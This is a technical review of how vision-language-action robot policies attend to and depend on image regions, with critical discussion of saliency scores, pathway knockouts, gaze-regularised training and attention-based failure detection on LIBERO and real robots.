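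These results can also be set against the attention weights. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 gives 18% of its image attention to the gripper and 19% to the rest of the robot. Hiding the gripper in background colour lowered success from 75.0% to 8.4%, while hiding the rest of the robot lowered it only to 52.6%. Nearly equal attention went with very unequal dependence. With black fill, the gap was much smaller, at 52.6% and 58.4%. (The same policy scored 93.5% on this suite before the knockouts, so figures from the two experiments shouldn't be mixed.)

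Results for a fourth policy, X-VLA, show why fixed object positions are a problem in a test bed. On LIBERO-Object, its success fell only from 98.6% to 94.2% when background colour covered the target object. Presumably it could still reach the right place because the objects barely move between runs. On the SIMPLER simulator, hiding the target lowered its success from 79.2% to 27.1%, though an attention map centred on the target would look equally convincing in both cases.

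### Scoring regions by random blurring

To hide an object, an experimenter must decide in advance what might matter. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead blur random parts of the image many times and work out which parts affect the action. They call the result the Interventional Significance Score. The blurring masks follow RISE, a method that *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) also tried on game-playing agents.

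The calculation starts with the action a* that the policy predicts from the normal images. A random mask m then divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and marks each cell as kept (1) or blurred (0). The policy predicts again from the partly blurred image V, and the squared distance between the two actions goes to every blurred cell. After N masks, the score of each location is

score = (1 / N(1 − p)) Σ ‖π(V) − a*‖² (1 − m)

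where p is the probability of keeping a cell. Dividing by N(1 − p), the expected number of times a cell is blurred, turns the sum into an average.

Suppose an image has only two regions, a mug and a wall, and p is 0.5, so the four possible masks are equally likely. Blurring the mug changes the action by 4, blurring the wall by 0.2, blurring both by 4.2, and blurring neither by 0. The mug's score is (4 + 4.2)/2 = 4.1, and the wall's is (0.2 + 4.2)/2 = 2.2. The scores rank the regions correctly, but the wall's is more than half the mug's even though its own effect is twenty times smaller, because one of the two masks that blur the wall also blurs the mug. The method is therefore better suited to ranking regions than to comparing the size of their effects.

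Zhang and colleagues use 100 masks and set p to 0.3. They describe p as the chance of keeping a cell in some passages and the chance of masking it in others, so it's unclear whether about 70% or about 30% of a test image is blurred. They chose the settings that disturbed the actions least, which isn't evidence that the scores are accurate. Each grid cell covers about 2% of the image, which is coarse enough that one cell may contain both the gripper and the table behind it. Scoring one step takes about 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for a normal prediction.

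Action distance also has drawbacks as a measure. If a robot can grasp a mug equally well from the left or the right, a slight blur might make the policy switch sides, producing a large action distance with no effect on the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a single dominant way of acting. π0.5 also starts each chunk from random noise, so the distance isolates the effect of the blur only when both predictions start from the same noise.

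### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

The study's second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, shows how much of this dependence is on irrelevant things. The simulator divides each image into the robot, the objects and surfaces the task needs, and a nuisance region containing everything else, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. The ratio is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lie in the nuisance region. If 40 of the top 100 pixels are there, the ratio is 0.4.

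Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. Across tasks, the ratio for the top 10% of pixels correlated with success at −0.77, so the policy tended to succeed less on tasks where its actions depended more on the background.

That correlation is the strongest of five, calculated at cut-offs from 1% to 20%, though all five were negative. The plot has 205 points, but they all come from one model on the same 41 tasks under five random seeds, and many tasks had nearly identical success rates every time.

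The correlation may also exaggerate how well the ratio predicts failure. Success averaged 59.1% on the familiar tasks and 24.0% on the new ones. If unfamiliar scenes also raise the ratio, the difference between the two groups could produce much of the correlation. Reporting the correlation within each group would help test this. Object size could also contribute, because the ratio doesn't correct for the size of the nuisance region. Tasks with small objects have a larger nuisance region, which raises the ratio by chance, and small objects are often harder to grasp.

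### What the fidelity test measures

Zhang and colleagues compared their Interventional Significance Score with attention weights by altering only the nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes. They added texture, warped the image or blurred patches of it, then checked whether frames with a larger change in action also had a larger change in the importance map. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72, respectively, for maps based on the Interventional Significance Score, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for maps based on attention weights.

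This test of "fidelity" shows that a map is sensitive to the same disturbances as the action, but not that it highlights the right places. The test measures the change in a map by cosine similarity, which compares two maps pixel by pixel. If every map were flipped from left to right, each pair would be exactly as similar as before and the correlations would be the same, even though every highlight would be on the wrong side of the image.

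The comparison also favours the new score because it is computed from the policy's actions, while attention weights are not. An alteration that changes the action will therefore tend to change the score's map too. One of the three alterations uses the same kind of random blurring as the score.

The attention figures also don't measure action-level attention. The weights come from the last block of π0.5's vision encoder, where image patches attend to each other before the policy has combined them with the instruction. Zhang and colleagues add up the attention that each patch receives from the others, so no action token is involved. Their result is a reason to distrust maps taken from the vision encoder, but the weights that link actions to patches could do better or worse on the same test.

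### Following the change to the end of the episode

A robot's movements change what it sees next, so it may correct a bad movement a second later, but a tiny error may also make it miss the handle of a mug. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore judges each input by whether the robot still completes the task when that input is removed or blocked, using OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks.

The study divides a successful run into three to six phases, at points where the robot's movement changes. The policy has four inputs: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's state and the instruction. A block is one input during one phase, so a task has 12 to 24 blocks. Removing a camera's block means replacing its images with an average image during that phase. The robot continues from wherever this takes it, with new images at each step, until it succeeds or runs out of time.

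Each block's importance is its Shapley value, the average gain in success from restoring it when the blocks are restored one at a time in many different orders. If either of two cameras is enough for a task, removing only one doesn't lower success, so both appear useless when tested separately. With Shapley values, the gain is assigned to whichever camera is restored first, so each averages 0.5.

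To check the ranking, Kim and Park removed the top one to five blocks and measured the loss in success (deletion), then kept only those blocks and measured how much success remained (insertion). In both columns, higher values indicate a better ranking.

| How they ranked the blocks | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from whole episodes | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success when removing one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
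| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking by the immediate change in the action works much better than ranking at random, so measures like the Interventional Significance Score give some guidance about what a task needs. But it works clearly worse than the Shapley ranking, which follows the whole episode. Some of that gap is expected, because the Shapley ranking uses the same replacements and the same measure of success as the test.

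Removing the most important blocks usually makes the robot fail, but the low insertion scores show that it also fails almost every time when it has only those blocks. For example, a camera can be essential during the grasp but of little use if the robot had no visual input while approaching the object.

Kim and Park repeated the ranking, replacing whole camera views with grey images, blurred images or noise. The rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 between pairs of methods. The choice of replacement mattered far more when Shi and colleagues hid single objects, probably because a black shape still shows where the object was, whereas a grey image covering the whole view does not.

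Later inputs sometimes compensated for missing earlier ones. Among pairs of blocks that seemed able to replace each other, the later block raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier one was present and by 8.2 points when it was missing. In a smaller sample of such pairs, the gripper drifted from its original path when the earlier block was missing, with the average distance growing from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm. Yet in 62.5% of the cases analysed, the later input helped the robot succeed without returning it to that path. A large change in the predicted actions can therefore be harmless if the robot finds another way to complete the task.

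The blocks are whole camera views, so this method can't identify which part of an image mattered, and Kim and Park didn't test attention weights. Agrawal and colleagues ran the closest equivalent test for attention. They hid image patches and, like Kim and Park, let the robot act until the end of the episode. On LIBERO, hiding the patches with the most early-layer attention did far more harm than hiding random ones, so at least for their small policy, the most-attended patches included some that it needed.

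## Can a policy attend to the right object and still reach for the wrong place?

Yes. As noted earlier, when an object is moved, π0.5's attention from the object's name usually follows it, but the arm mostly doesn't. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues traced this to two routes by which the instruction influences the action. One draws the arm towards the object in the current image. The other draws it towards the object's old place and usually has the stronger influence.

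### Two shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks, in which the robot picks up a named grocery item and puts it in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted it as a reach if it closed on the requested object. Measuring task success alone would have counted going to the wrong place and dropping the right object as the same failure.

The experiments used two changes from LIBERO-PRO: Position, which swaps the locations of the requested object and another object, and Task, which requests a different object in the same scene. The Task change was tested only in scenes where the original task's location, the requested object's training location and its current location were all different. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each location, out of 100 or 200 episodes per model.

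| Model | Position: old place | Position: requested object | Task: original task's place | Task: requested object's training place | Task: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

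OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly take the scene shortcut, returning to the original task's location regardless of the instruction. The three π models mostly take the instruction shortcut, going to where the requested object was in training, even if another object is there now.

Only π0.5 ever reached a moved object under the Position change. Under the Task change, it reached the requested object in 2 of 200 episodes.

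### Attention from the name and from the action

A policy might return to the old place because it can't find the object in the image. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured attention to the patches that show the object, relative to the image average. They measured it from the words for the object (name attention) and from the action tokens (action attention).

Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention from the object's name to the patches showing it averaged 6.4 times the image average. When the instruction named a different object, attention from that name to the same patches was only 1.3 times the average, so the object wasn't attracting attention just by standing out. In the other four models measured, attention from the name to the moved object was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. Those models may fail to locate the object, but π0.5 usually locates it.

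π0.5 seems to have kept this ability from PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which all three π models are built. PaliGemma's name attention also favours moved objects. After general robot training, π0.5 still showed the pattern, while π0 and π0-FAST had lost it, before any of them trained on LIBERO.

Attention from the object's name to the image doesn't show that the object's location influences the action. Action tokens can use a location marked in the image only if the image tokens contain information about the name. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues changed only the object's name and measured how much each image token's keys changed. In π0.5, the keys for patches showing the old or newly named object changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those for patches showing neither. In π0, they changed only about half as much as those for the other patches.

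### Cutting the two routes

Information from the instruction can reach the action tokens by two routes. In what Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction and action tokens then attend to the image. In the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction itself. The researchers blocked each pathway with an attention knockout in every layer and at every denoising step.

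They also counted reaches more strictly here. LIBERO-Object has only two training locations for all its target objects, and in two of the five tasks the swap puts the requested object at the other one. The arm might go there out of habit, so closes on the object in those tasks don't count as reaches. These are the results for π0.5, in numbers of episodes out of 200:

| Blocked pathway | Reaches | Closes at the old place | Tasks completed | Reaches in the original scenes |
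|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 | 200 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 | – |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 | 199 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 | – |

(Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because the stricter count applies only to reaches.)

Without the grounding pathway, π0.5 never reached the moved object, so its few correct reaches depended on that pathway. It reached the object more than twice as often without the direct pathway as with both pathways intact. The policy was already using the object's current location, but the direct pathway often outweighed that information.

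Disruption from the knockouts is a poor explanation for a rise from 15 completed tasks to 81, though it could explain some of the fall from 29 reaches to 0. But when Zhang and colleagues blocked the grounding pathway in the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 213 of 250 episodes, so the block hadn't disabled the arm.

Blocking the direct pathway raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81 but barely changed action attention to the moved object, which was 1.04 times its usual value in the median episode. A heatmap of the object would have looked much the same in both cases, since it shows how much weight the object's patches receive but not the competing influence of the instruction. Blocking the grounding pathway lowered action attention to 0.54 times its usual value.

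The conflict does not show in the original scenes because both pathways direct the policy to the same place. With the direct pathway blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' knockouts, in which blocking the instruction had a small effect.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the action tokens and the image tokens different instructions. In the orange juice task, the action tokens received an instruction for a second object, and 16 of 50 first gripper closes were at that object's training location. None were there when the action tokens received the usual instruction or no instruction. The direct pathway can therefore carry information about a particular destination, though they tested this on only two tasks.

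But the instruction shortcut doesn't explain every return to the old place. With both pathways blocked, the instruction can't influence the action, yet the gripper still closed at the old place in 86 episodes. The scene itself must also cause some of these returns, a possibility Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Strengthening one pathway and removing the other

If the two pathways compete, changing their relative strength should redirect the arm without any retraining. Zhang and colleagues do this with Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). At each denoising step, π0.5 predicts a velocity v for the action chunk. PSG also predicts the velocity with each pathway blocked and takes the differences:

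v_g = v − v(grounding blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct blocked)

It then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where a = 5 and b = 1. The grounding block here is narrower than in the knockouts: it stops only the main camera's image tokens from attending to the names of objects. PSG changes the arm's movement but not the opening and closing of the gripper.

Suppose positive velocities move the arm towards the object and negative ones move it towards the object's old place. The normal velocity is −1.0. It is −1.2 without the grounding pathway and −0.4 without the direct one, so v_g is 0.2 and v_d is −0.6. PSG gives −1.0 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.6, which moves the arm towards the object. Removing only the direct effect would give −0.4, and the arm would still move towards the old place.

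| Test | Reaches, π0.5 | Reaches, with PSG | Success, π0.5 | Success, with PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position change, Object | 22.0% | 52.6% | 16.6% | 40.8% |
| Position change, Goal | 75.8% | 87.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% |
| Position change, Spatial | 90.0% | 90.0% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Original LIBERO | – | – | 96.7% | 95.2% |

Zhang and colleagues chose a and b using some of the episodes in this test. The reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on Object episodes that shared no task or starting state with them.

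CAG, an existing method that strengthens the whole instruction, helped much less. It raised reaches on the Object suite only to 26.6% and left success at 16.4%. For the alphabet soup, it lowered reaches from 21 to 5 of 50, mostly because the gripper closed on the butter in the soup's old place. We would expect this if strengthening the instruction also strengthens the shortcut.

PSG's gains are uneven, and the arm still almost never reached the salad dressing, BBQ sauce, ketchup or tomato sauce, four of the ten objects. For the BBQ sauce, π0.5's name attention doesn't favour the right object, so there is no useful signal to amplify. The same wrong reach can therefore come from failing to locate an object or from locating it and reaching elsewhere.

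Reaching the object isn't always enough to complete the task. In LIBERO-Goal scenes with objects moved more than 30 cm, PSG raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%. Replacing its grounding signal with a push towards the object's true position raised the rate to 81%, but the robot completed only 18% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy that fails after an object moves may still have the skill to act at the new position. That fits many of the Object results, but these long moves evidently cause other problems too.

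### How far the explanation reaches

Only π0.5 clearly shows a competing pathway overriding correct attention. π0 also uses the instruction shortcut, but with its direct pathway blocked, it still closed the gripper at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes. Its remembered locations may travel through the image tokens, in which case the pathway labeled "grounding" doesn't carry only grounding information. Zhang and colleagues ran the knockouts only on these two models, in simulation and with one type of arm. The pathways aren't fully separate, because in both models the instruction tokens also attend to the image.

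These models do not always return to the old place. Under the Position change in the Spatial suite, π0 reached the requested bowl in 90.0% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 85.4%. In separate tests on LIBERO-Goal, π0 reached 42.5% of objects moved less than 20 cm and none of those moved further. Visual feedback may be enough to make a small correction but not to send the arm somewhere new.

LIBERO-PRO found similar behaviour. The success of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. The arm also still fetched the salad dressing when its instruction was replaced with a meaningless string of letters, as the scene shortcut would predict. The paper concludes that the policies don't locate objects in the current image, but the name attention and the knockouts suggest that this is too strong for π0.5.

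Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested the effects of moving the target and adding distractors separately. Several policies, including π0 and π0-FAST, did only slightly worse with distractors but much worse when the target moved. Fei and colleagues take the small effect of distractors as a sign that the policies attend to the target. But they didn't measure attention, and a policy heading for a memorised location would ignore distractors too. They also found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite when the instruction was left blank. When they asked for another object in the same scene, its success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. This agrees with the scene shortcut that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenVLA-OFT.

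In VLA-Trace, Shi and colleagues edited the objects named in seven LIBERO-10 instructions. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" lowered success from 75% to 30%, while changing "tomato sauce" to "ketchup" raised it from 55% to 60%. They conclude that the text has limited influence and that the policy often stays with the original task. But their table omits which policy they tested and whether success meant completing the original request or the edited one. If it meant the original, the drop to 30% could mean that the arm often obeyed the new instruction. The edits evidently matter in some tasks, but the results don't show how often the arm switched to the newly named object. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 trials each, so the ketchup increase may come from a single episode.

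The problem also occurs on real robots. Jiang and colleagues used six familiar scenes and requested a visible, reachable object other than the original target. π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of trials and the requested object in 10.8%. GR00T N1.7 went for the original target in 94.2% and the requested object in 4.2%.

However, these results look more like a scene shortcut, while π0.5 mostly took the instruction shortcut in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues also saw π0.5 reach for the original target in 86.5% of trials. The choice of scenes may explain some of the difference. LIBERO-Object has only two training locations, so both shortcuts often lead to the same place, but Zhang and colleagues picked scenes where the two lead to different places.

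Jiang and colleagues also found that attention from the new target's name can stay on the original object. Their real-robot trials therefore confirm that policies reach for the wrong object, but not that they had located the right one first. Blocking the two pathways on a real arm would help settle whether they had.

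## Is attention useful for training policies and for catching failures?

Several robot policies have succeeded more often after training that moved their attention onto task-relevant regions, and attention can also help flag a failing run before it ends. It is less clear whether the change in attention causes the gains, because adding a training loss also changes the features the policy computes, and most experiments don't separate the two effects.

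### Copying where people look

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, add a gaze term to the ordinary action loss:

L = L_action + λ Σ G_j ln(G_j / S_j)

G_j is the share of human gaze on patch j, and S_j is the share of the policy's attention there. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two maps match. If people give a mug 80% of their gaze, the divergence is 0.19 when the policy splits its attention evenly between the mug and everything else, and 0.83 when it puts only 20% on the mug. The robot needs no gaze data after training.

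Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so a separate network predicts the gaze from short video clips. The attention comes from the last layer of the vision-language model, where a query summarises the whole instruction, so any effect on the action tokens' attention is indirect.

With the gaze loss, average success on the four LIBERO suites rose from 82.0% to 90.8% for π0 and from 68.5% to 74.2% for OpenVLA. The gains on three real-robot tasks were 8 to 12 percentage points. The share of predicted gaze falling on the policy's ten most-attended patches rose from 19% to 51%. However, the π0 baseline was weak, since *Look Where It Matters* reports about 94% for π0 on the same suites. The gaze loss may partly have made up for a baseline that needed more training.

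Pani and Yang also tried other targets for the attention, with these results for π0 on LIBERO-Spatial:

| Target | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9 |
| Gaze predicted from video | 95.5 |
| Same, with the predictor tuned on recorded eye movements | 94.8 |
| Gaze predicted from single frames | 86.3 |
| Equal weight on every patch | 57.1 |

The uniform target shows that an extra loss on attention doesn't help by itself. But it is a harsh control, because training the policy to attend to everything equally could do harm whether or not gaze contains useful information. The single-frame predictor is a fairer comparison. It estimates where people look in a still image, without using information about task progress, and it brought almost no gain.

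Gaze recorded during a different task would be an even better control, because it would be just as concentrated but in the wrong places. *GazeAct* (2026) includes a similar control, a target that always marks the centre of the image. Real human gaze worked better than the central target, a uniform target and pseudo-gaze.

Most of the gain on LIBERO-Spatial came from two of the ten tasks. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate, and from 70.3% to 100% when it was on the cabinet. The uniform target also raised success on the next-to-plate task, to 70.7%, so human gaze may not explain the whole improvement.

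The strength of the gaze loss also matters. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites for Pani and Yang and over three manipulation tasks for *GazeAct*.

| Weight λ | Pani and Yang | *GazeAct* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0 | 61.0 |
| 0.001 | 90.8 | 75.7 |
| 0.01 | 82.2 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 41.6 | 31.3 |

Training a policy's attention to match human gaze helps when the gaze loss has a small weight, but a large weight ruins the policy. The policy may need to attend to things that people check only briefly, or the gaze loss may outweigh the action loss.

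Training attention may not be the best use of gaze data. In *Gaze Prompts* (2026), a single π0 policy trained on six tasks succeeded in 20.8% of 120 runs without gaze, 29.2% with an auxiliary gaze loss and 49.2% with gaze given as a prompt. The auxiliary loss added only ten successes, which could be chance.

### Regions chosen by another model

*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a vision-language model in place of human gaze. The model processes 25 evenly spaced frames from a demonstration to establish the context and a vocabulary of relevant things. The method then builds a saliency map from soft-edged spots and trains the policy's last convolutional feature map to match it. This training shapes how strongly features respond at each location rather than shaping attention weights.

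The tests use simulated driving and compare the method with plain behavioural cloning and six methods that use human gaze. Each is judged by a driving score that combines success, safety and efficiency. This comparison can show whether the chosen regions are useful for training, but not whether the policy drives better because it relies on them.

A vision-language model also tends to name objects, but what matters for an action isn't always an object. A driver changing lanes needs to attend to the gap between two cars, much as the Atari agents needed to attend to the empty space in front of a bullet.

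### Training attention on the policy's own dependence

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, take the target from the policy itself. They first train π0.5 on demonstrations until it predicts actions well, then freeze it and measure which parts of the image its predictions depend on. For a region S, the score is

r(S) = L_act(image with S suppressed) − L_act(image)

The Interventional Significance Score measures how far the policy's action moves from its own earlier prediction, while ActGaze measures how much worse the policy predicts the demonstrator's action. Both predictions use the same noise, so they differ only in the blur.

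Zhu and colleagues justify the score with a result about ideal predictors. Let Y be the target, Ŷ the best prediction from the whole image, and Ŷ₋S the best prediction without region S. With squared error,

E‖Y − Ŷ₋S‖² − E‖Y − Ŷ‖² = E‖Ŷ − Ŷ₋S‖²

The left side is the extra error caused by losing S, and the right side is how much the prediction changes. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if S adds nothing to what remains visible. So if two cameras show a socket equally well, it could score zero in each view.

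The real policy is an imperfect predictor that never trained on blurred images, so a blur can raise its error just by looking unfamiliar, or occasionally lower it. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the scores as estimates of relevance, not causal effects.

Scoring every region of every frame would be slow. A small network, the gaze head, instead learns to predict the scores from the unaltered images, the robot's state and the instruction. At each training step, ActGaze blurs two candidate regions per camera, each a block of four patches, and normalises their scores into shares q. If blurring the socket raises the loss by 0.006 and blurring the table raises it by 0.002, dividing by the total gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The gaze head predicts shares q̂ and trains on

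L_gaze = −Σ_v w_v Σ_k q_vk ln q̂_vk

where v runs over the cameras and k over the candidates. The weight w_v reflects how much the loss rises when ActGaze masks the whole of camera v.

The last stage freezes the gaze head and trains the policy again, with

L_refine = L_act + λ‖α − ĝ‖²

Here α is the action tokens' attention over all the patches, and ĝ is the gaze head's map. Unlike Pani and Yang's loss, this one acts directly on action-to-image attention.

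Zhu and colleagues tested the result on four real-robot tasks that require millimetre precision or better. They also had people draw boxes around the region most relevant to the current step, such as the opening during an insertion, and measured how much of the attention fell inside the boxes.

| Task | Attention in boxes, π0.5 | Attention in boxes, ActGaze | Success, π0.5 | Success, ActGaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
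| Insert a straw | 14.0% | 37.3% | 37/50 | 44/50 |
| Insert a hose | 12.0% | 30.7% | 34/50 | 46/50 |
| Join LEGO bricks | 21.2% | 38.0% | 44/50 | 48/50 |
| Plug in a connector | 17.9% | 36.9% | 39/50 | 45/50 |
| Average | 16.3% | 35.7% | 77.0% | 91.5% |

The gaze head's maps put 40.3% of their weight inside the boxes, although it was never given their locations. The regions that π0.5 depends on therefore match human judgement better than the regions it attends to, which is some of the clearest evidence that the two differ.

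The overall gain, from 154 to 183 successes in 200 attempts, is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The gains on single tasks are less certain. On the LEGO task, the unmodified π0.5 scored 88% in this experiment, 78% at the start of another and 90% in a third, so sessions can differ by more than ActGaze's 8-point gain. However, the comparisons within each table were made in the same session.

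The largest gains in attention alignment and in success also came on different tasks, the straw task for alignment and the hose task for success. With four tasks, this neither supports nor refutes a causal link between the two.

### What the ablations rule out

On the straw and LEGO tasks, the full method succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts. When Zhu and colleagues trained the gaze head through the action loss alone, without the blurring scores, it produced a nearly uniform map, and aligning the policy to that map gave 15 successes. Training the gaze head and the policy together from the start gave 25 successes, because the scores of a policy that can't yet act are unreliable.

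These results show that adding the gaze head, the extra training stage or an arbitrary alignment loss is not enough, so the content of the target matters. But the first ablation has the same weakness as Pani and Yang's control, because it also compares against a uniform map and not against a map concentrated on the wrong region.

The ablations also don't show that measured dependence is a better target than regions from an external model. Zhu and colleagues compared ActGaze with two methods that use boxes from an object detector. On the hose and connector tasks, these two methods succeeded in 22 and 25 of 40 attempts, compared with 35 for ActGaze. One makes the policy output the box's coordinates before it acts, and the other makes it reconstruct the image inside the box, so neither trains attention to match the boxes. A direct comparison would use the detector's boxes in ActGaze's alignment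 loss.

Zhu and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure four times on the LEGO task, measuring the latest policy's scores each time. Success rose from 78% to 90% in the first round and only to 92% after that. The alignment of the gaze head, which reflects the policy's dependence, also improved only marginally in the later rounds. The first round may therefore have changed the policy's attention much more than its dependence. However, the scores are relative, so they might not show a general increase in how much the policy uses the image.

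If ActGaze made the policy rely less on irrelevant things, it should help most in clutter. With loose LEGO pieces scattered around the target, ActGaze succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts and π0.5 in 13. Under a strong lamp, each succeeded in 11. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out a useful effect, but these results provide little support for one.

ActGaze can also reinforce a shortcut. If π0.5 uses the edge of the table as a cue for where the socket usually is, blurring the edge will raise the loss, and the gaze head will mark the edge as relevant. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such biases can persist through repeated rounds.

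*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives more direct evidence against assuming that attention controls the action. Its experiment penalised the action tokens' attention to the image so that the policy would follow the instruction instead of visual shortcuts. More than 90% of the attention moved to language in every model tested. This helped versions of SmolVLA, but the actions of π0 and π0.5 still did not follow the instruction reliably.

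### Concentrated attention can be wrong

Training on human muscle activity can also change attention. In *Robo-EMG* (Pani, Li and colleagues, 2026), volunteers wore muscle sensors while steering a robot by remote control. The policy, based on π0.5, learned to predict a summary of the muscle signals as well as the actions, and it didn't need the sensors afterwards. Average success over nine real tasks rose from 40.9% to 58.9%.

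Pani and colleagues also found that the policy's attention became more concentrated. Its entropy, averaged over three cameras, fell from 0.753 to 0.412 on a scale where 1 means attention is spread evenly over the image.

Lower entropy doesn't show whether the attention became more relevant. If attention is spread evenly over 10 of 256 patches, the scaled entropy is about 0.42 whether those patches show the drawer handle or a blank wall. An attention sink would also lower the entropy, and π0.5's vision encoder is known to produce patches that stay bright whatever the camera images show.

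The heatmaps in the paper show more attention near the handle and gripper, but both these and the entropy figures come from a single drawer-opening episode. Pani and colleagues describe the change in attention as only a possible explanation for the higher success rate. The policy may instead have learned about timing or effort from the muscle signals.

Too much concentration can hurt performance even when the attention is in the right area. *Focus and Follow* (2026) describes a method that assigns more image patches to the regions a policy attends to and fewer to the rest. When attention determined about 65% of the allocation, success was 21.6 percentage points higher than with an even distribution. When attention determined all of it, 17.3 points of that gain were lost, apparently because a robot placing a part needs some view of its surroundings.

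### Masking and zooming while the robot acts

Other methods use attention at run time to change what the policy sees. *ATA* fades the less-attended parts of an image to grey, then lets the policy predict again. If A is the attention at one location, μ the map's average and σ its standard deviation, the share of the original image that remains there is

M = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − μ)/σ))

A location with average attention keeps half its original colour, and one two standard deviations above average keeps 88%. ATA includes a second mask, which highlights a cone in front of the gripper and doesn't use attention.

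| Policy | Original | Attention mask | Both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 75.9% | 79.6% | 81.1% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 85.9% | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| HybridVLA, eight RLBench tasks | 71.3% | 73.6% | 76.8% |

On a real robot, the two masks raised the success rate for stacking three blocks from 68% to 74%, and from 46% to 56% with distracting objects nearby.

The gains from attention are small and depend on tuning. For OpenVLA, the best layer was 5 in one LIBERO suite and 20 in the others, and the best interval between masked frames was 50 or 100 steps. The paper lists automatic selection of these settings as future work. If the settings were chosen using the same runs as the reported scores, some of the improvement may come from selecting settings that scored well by chance.

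It is also strange that masking more frames gave a lower average. Masking only the first frame raised OpenVLA's average to 78.3%, even though that frame determines just one of its actions. Masking every twentieth frame, which uses the attention map far more often, gave only about 76.5%. Repeated masking may hurt the performance of a policy that never trained on greyed-out images, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the mask reliably keeps what the policy needs visible.

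ATA's controls blur a whole frame. Blurring the first frame lowers OpenVLA's success rate to 73.9%, and blurring a random later one lowers it to 75.7%. These drops show that the policy needs a clear image, but a mask taken from another task would better test whether the attention map matters.

AtVLA, the policy in *Look Where It Matters*, starts from π0 and samples several action chunks from different noise. If their movements disagree by more than a set threshold, it crops and enlarges the region with the most distinctive attention, then predicts again using both the crop and the original image. It does this at about 30% of the points where it plans a new chunk, and the whole system needs 1.4 to 1.6 times as much computation as π0.

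AtVLA's average success on LIBERO was 98.4%, compared with 94.2% for π0. On a real robot, the paper reports a rise from 46.5% to 69.0%. (Its results for individual tasks average a few points lower for both policies.)

Attention-guided cropping accounts for only part of this gain. AtVLA also has register tokens, extra tokens that keep stray information out of the image patches. With registers but no cropping, it reached about 97.2% on LIBERO, achieving roughly three quarters of the gain. Cropping without registers reached 96.2%, but an external vision-language model chose those crops. AtVLA's lead over that variant could come from the registers, better crops or both. Adding registers to the variant with external crops would separate these effects.

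The attention that picks the crops is also partly supervised, because an extra training loss pulls the action tokens' attention into annotated regions around the relevant objects.

### Can attention reveal a failing run?

Attention is easier to use for catching failures than for training policies, because monitoring only requires that attention differ between successful and failed runs, whether or not it causes the failures.

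*DTP* (2026) found that, in three robot policies, failed episodes had more attention on unimportant regions than successful ones. But failure can itself change attention, because a robot's cameras show a different scene once it has dropped a mug or moved to the wrong shelf.

Looking only at the start of an episode reduces this problem. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) measured how strongly one attention head focused on the current target in 80 long episodes, 36 of which failed. Early in the episode, this measure predicted success with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. Over the whole episode, the AUC was 0.70. Attention to the object's destination, which didn't matter yet, had an AUC of 0.55, close to chance, so the signal depended on where attention fell and not only on how concentrated it was.

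Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, built a monitor that follows attention through the whole run. At each prediction, it multiplies the attention weights by gradients, as in the repairs discussed earlier, to emphasise patches that influence the action. It then adds up the attention on each object:

s_o = Σ a_p c_po

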